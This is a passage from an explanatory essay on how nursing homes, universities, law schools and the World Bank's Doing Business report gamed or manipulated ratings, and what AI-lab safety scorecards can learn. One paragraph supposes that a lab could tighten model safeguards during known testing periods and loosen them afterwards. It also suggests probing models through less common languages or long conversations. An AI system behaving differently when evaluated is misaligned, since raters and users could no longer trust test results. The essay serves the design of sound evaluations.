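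In July 2022 CMS used the payroll data to add weekend staffing and staff turnover to the ratings. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) had found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends in 2017 and 2018. But *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) finds that the turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

The payroll reform fixed the staffing figures, but homes still report their own falls and have an incentive to hide them. A home that reports a fall can get a lower score for it, like the fictional lab Calder with its incident count. The health department's inspector general found that homes failed to report 43% of the falls that left Medicare residents with a major injury and put them in hospital (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025).

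### Columbia's class sizes

Tegmark hoped AI executives would come to care about their safety grades as American universities care about the annual U.S. News & World Report ranking, which also relied on self-reported figures. Columbia University climbed in that ranking from 18th in 1988 to joint second in 2021. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, published an analysis of the figures behind this rise. Columbia had told U.S. News that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public directory and got between 63% and 67%.

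He also questioned the $3.1 billion that Columbia said it spent on instruction, which was more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton reported combined. He argued that the total included much of the cost of treating patients at Columbia's medical centre. If so, Columbia reclassified spending on a much larger scale than a charity that counts a manager's pay as program spending.

U.S. News removed Columbia from its ranking in July 2022. In September, Columbia admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, and put the share of small classes at 57.1%, even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. U.S. News then placed it 18th, relying largely on government data and its own survey of the university's reputation. A year later, Columbia rose to 12th under a new ranking method, although it had stopped sending U.S. News data. In 2025, Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students who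 said the false figures had led them to overpay.

One professor used public documents to find what U.S. News had missed for years. U.S. News had little reason to look, because checking hundreds of universities costs money and a scandal hurts the ranking's reputation as well as the university's. Rating bodies could publish every figure a lab gives them, so that the lab's employees and rivals can check it against what they know.

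### How law schools reshaped themselves

Most of what universities did to improve their rank was legal, and the best account of it is about law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 deans, administrators and students for research they published in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Reactivity means that people change what they do because someone is measuring it.

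Some changes were plain gaming. U.S. News counted entrance test scores only for full-time first-year students, so some schools put applicants with low scores into part-time programs or admitted them as second-year transfers. Because it counted teachers in the autumn, a school could ask professors to take leave in the spring. Some schools gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they would count as employed.

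Espeland and Sauder considered other changes more important, and these were harder to call cheating. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. They spent heavily on brochures for academics at other schools, who would fill in the U.S. News reputation survey. Careers staff tracked down graduates to ask about their jobs, which left less time to help current students find work. Many deans thought the ranking was a poor measure of a school's quality but changed their schools to suit it anyway, because applicants, employers and their own universities' leaders took notice when a school dropped.

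The ranking was also partly self-fulfilling. Few academics know much about most of the country's nearly 200 law schools, so those answering the survey could easily rely on last year's ranking. A school that fell for a trivial reason might then get a worse reputation, which would keep its rank low. The same could happen with the AI Safety Index, since some reviewers have served on every panel and know how each lab did before.

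Interviews can't show how many schools did each of these things, and people may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway. But the schools' methods match the formula closely. U.S. News removed the advantage of moving low-scoring applicants into part-time programs when it began counting part-time students in 2009, but it still didn't count transfer students.

### The boycott and the new weights

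In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had always ranked first, announced that it would stop sending the magazine data. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 schools had joined them by early 2023. Heather Gerken, Yale's dean, objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting careers in public interest law, because it gave little credit for graduates on fellowships their school paid for. She also said it pushed schools to award scholarships based on test scores.

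U.S. News kept ranking the law schools that boycotted its rankings. The American Bar Association requires accredited law schools to publish data on admissions, jobs and bar exam results, so U.S. News used those figures for every school and dropped measures that only the schools could supply, such as spending per student. It also changed the weights.

| Measure | Weight before | Weight from 2023 |
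|---|---|---|
| Jobs ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Passing it within two years | Not counted | 7% |
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Students' test scores and earlier grades | 20% | 9% |

The new weights put more emphasis on students' outcomes than on their credentials when they applied. U.S. News also began giving full credit for fellowships that a school funds, which addressed one of Gerken's complaints. But that makes it easier for a school to raise its employment figure by paying its own graduates, as some did at the time of Espeland and Sauder's research. Doing so costs more than it did then, because the job has to be full-time and last at least a year.

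Yale tied for first with Stanford in the next ranking, so the boycott did it little harm. The boycott produced a better-documented ranking, but it succeeded because the most prestigious schools led it and because public data from the bar association already existed. When xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, the institute had no equivalent data to use instead.

U.S. News revised its main university ranking in September 2023. It dropped class size and the share of professors with the highest degree in their field, both of which Columbia had misreported. This removed the incentive to misreport them, but the ranking also lost some useful information, since students probably care about small classes. Vanderbilt fell from 13th to 18th and sharply criticised the new method. U.S. News could have kept class size and checked it against course directories, but that would have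 taken more work than dropping it.

### Doing Business and pressure on the rater

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked up to 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years after its government made climbing the ranking a goal. For most countries the bank looked only at the largest business city, and for India at Delhi and Mumbai. A government could therefore improve its rank with reforms that did nothing for firms elsewhere, much as carmakers had improved their ratings by strengthening only one side of the car.

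That weakness was well known, but the report ended because of misconduct inside the bank. In 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data, and the bank found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th but lowered Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th.

The bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021 that senior figures had pressed staff to improve China's ranking while the bank was seeking member countries' support for a capital increase. The report named Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and aides to Jim Yong Kim, then its president. Georgieva, who by then ran the International Monetary Fund, denied acting improperly, and the fund's board kept her in the job after reviewing the matter. The bank closed *Doing Business* the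 day it released the findings.

The people changing the figures worked for the rater, so no choice of indicators would have prevented this. The bank also sold advice to governments on how to improve their business rules. An outside panel that reviewed the report in 2021 recommended ending advice aimed at raising a country's score. SaferAI had a similar conflict of interest, which it disclosed, when it graded a safety framework it had helped G42 write.

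The replacement, called B-READY, appeared in October 2024. It has several safeguards against both kinds of problem:

- The bank publishes the detailed data and the scoring rules, so outsiders can recalculate a country's scores and see if a figure has changed.
- A public manual sets out how staff collect and approve data, and how they should handle attempts to influence it.
- Besides asking lawyers and other experts what the rules are, the bank surveys thousands of companies about how long things take in practice. A government can't raise that part of the score just by passing a law.
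- There is no single overall ranking. Each country gets separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice.

The last safeguard reduces the value of changing one number, since there is no headline rank to protect.

Replacing *Doing Business* with B-READY left a five-year gap between the last *Doing Business* report, in October 2019, and the first B-READY edition. Coverage also fell, from 190 economies to 50 in the first edition and 101 in the second. The safeguards make it more likely that someone would notice manipulation, but nobody has yet shown that they work under pressure. That would be hard to show, because when a safeguard succeeds there is no manipulation to find.

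### Which repair suits which fault

Each repair fixes a particular fault, and some cost more than others, so a rating body that picks the wrong one can spend a lot and leave the problem in place. For example, IIHS wouldn't have learned how well cars protected the passenger's side by publishing its raw data, and more thorough testing wouldn't have solved the World Bank's problem.

| Repair | Fault it suits | Cost | Can a lab scorecard use it? |
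|---|---|---|---|
| Test what nobody tested | Improvement only where the rater looks | Moderate to high, and it recurs with each new product | Yes for public models; unreleased ones need labs' permission or a law |
| Replace self-reports with records | False, selective or well-timed figures | High at first, then lower | Only in part; most useful records need access or a law |
| Drop or reweight measures | Measures that are uncheckable or reward the wrong thing | Low | Yes |
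| Close and restart | Loss of trust in the rater itself | Very high | Yes, but the safeguards are cheaper to adopt early |

Testing the untested side is the fix lab raters could copy soonest. The smaller, cheaper models that labs sell alongside their flagships are an obvious counterpart to the extended-cab F-150. Ratings concentrate on the flagships, but many customers use the cheaper models. A rating body could also try the same harmful requests in less common languages, in long conversations, or through the developer interface instead of the consumer app. It would need only an account and some money to test models on public sale.

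A rater should also vary the date of its tests. Nursing homes improved for a few days because they had some idea of when inspectors would come, and a lab could tighten its safeguards around a known testing period, then relax them if customers complained about refusals. No one has shown that a lab does this. A rater can check cheaply by repeating a sample of its tests on unannounced dates from ordinary customer accounts.

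Neither method covers models that a lab uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones. To assess those, a rating body depends on the kind of access that auditors such as METR have negotiated, or on a law that gives someone access.

Payroll records worked for nursing homes because the homes already kept them for another purpose, and falsifying them would have caused problems with wages and taxes. Labs have some similar records. Bills from cloud companies show how much computing a lab bought, and contracts with outside testers show when testing began and who could stop publication. A tester can confirm the start date and who could stop publication without any new law if its contract allows. But a cloud bill doesn't show whether the chips were running safety research. When a scorecard measures the share of computing spent on safety, the bill can therefore correct the total but not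 the amount labeled as safety research, which is the easiest part to relabel.

The nursing home case suggests that a rating body shouldn't expect labs to volunteer most other records. Getting records from nursing homes took eight years, even though CMS had a law behind it, paid for much of the homes' care, and gave its lowest staffing rating to homes whose data it couldn't verify. California and the EU already receive some reports from labs but keep much of this material from the public. A law that made a few of these figures, such as the dates of outside tests, public in a common format would give raters what U.S. News got from the bar association's data.

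Reweighting is easy enough that a rating body can do it in every edition, but each change makes grades harder to compare over time and gives those whose grades fall a reason to complain. It suits indicators that carry little information to begin with. The AI Safety Index could stop giving credit for signing the Seoul commitments and lose almost no information. If it dropped whistleblowing because labs' answers were hard to verify, as U.S. News did with class sizes, labs would have less reason to treat whistleblowers well.

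Lab raters have had no scandal like the World Bank's, but they face some of the same pressures. Many work in a small field where a reviewer may later want a job at a lab, and a rating body may need a lab's cooperation for its next edition. The rating body could log every request from a lab to change a grade and publish the log with the results. Labs should still be able to point out errors before publication, since Stanford's Transparency Index got fuller disclosures that way, but readers would see what each lab asked for and whether its grade changed.
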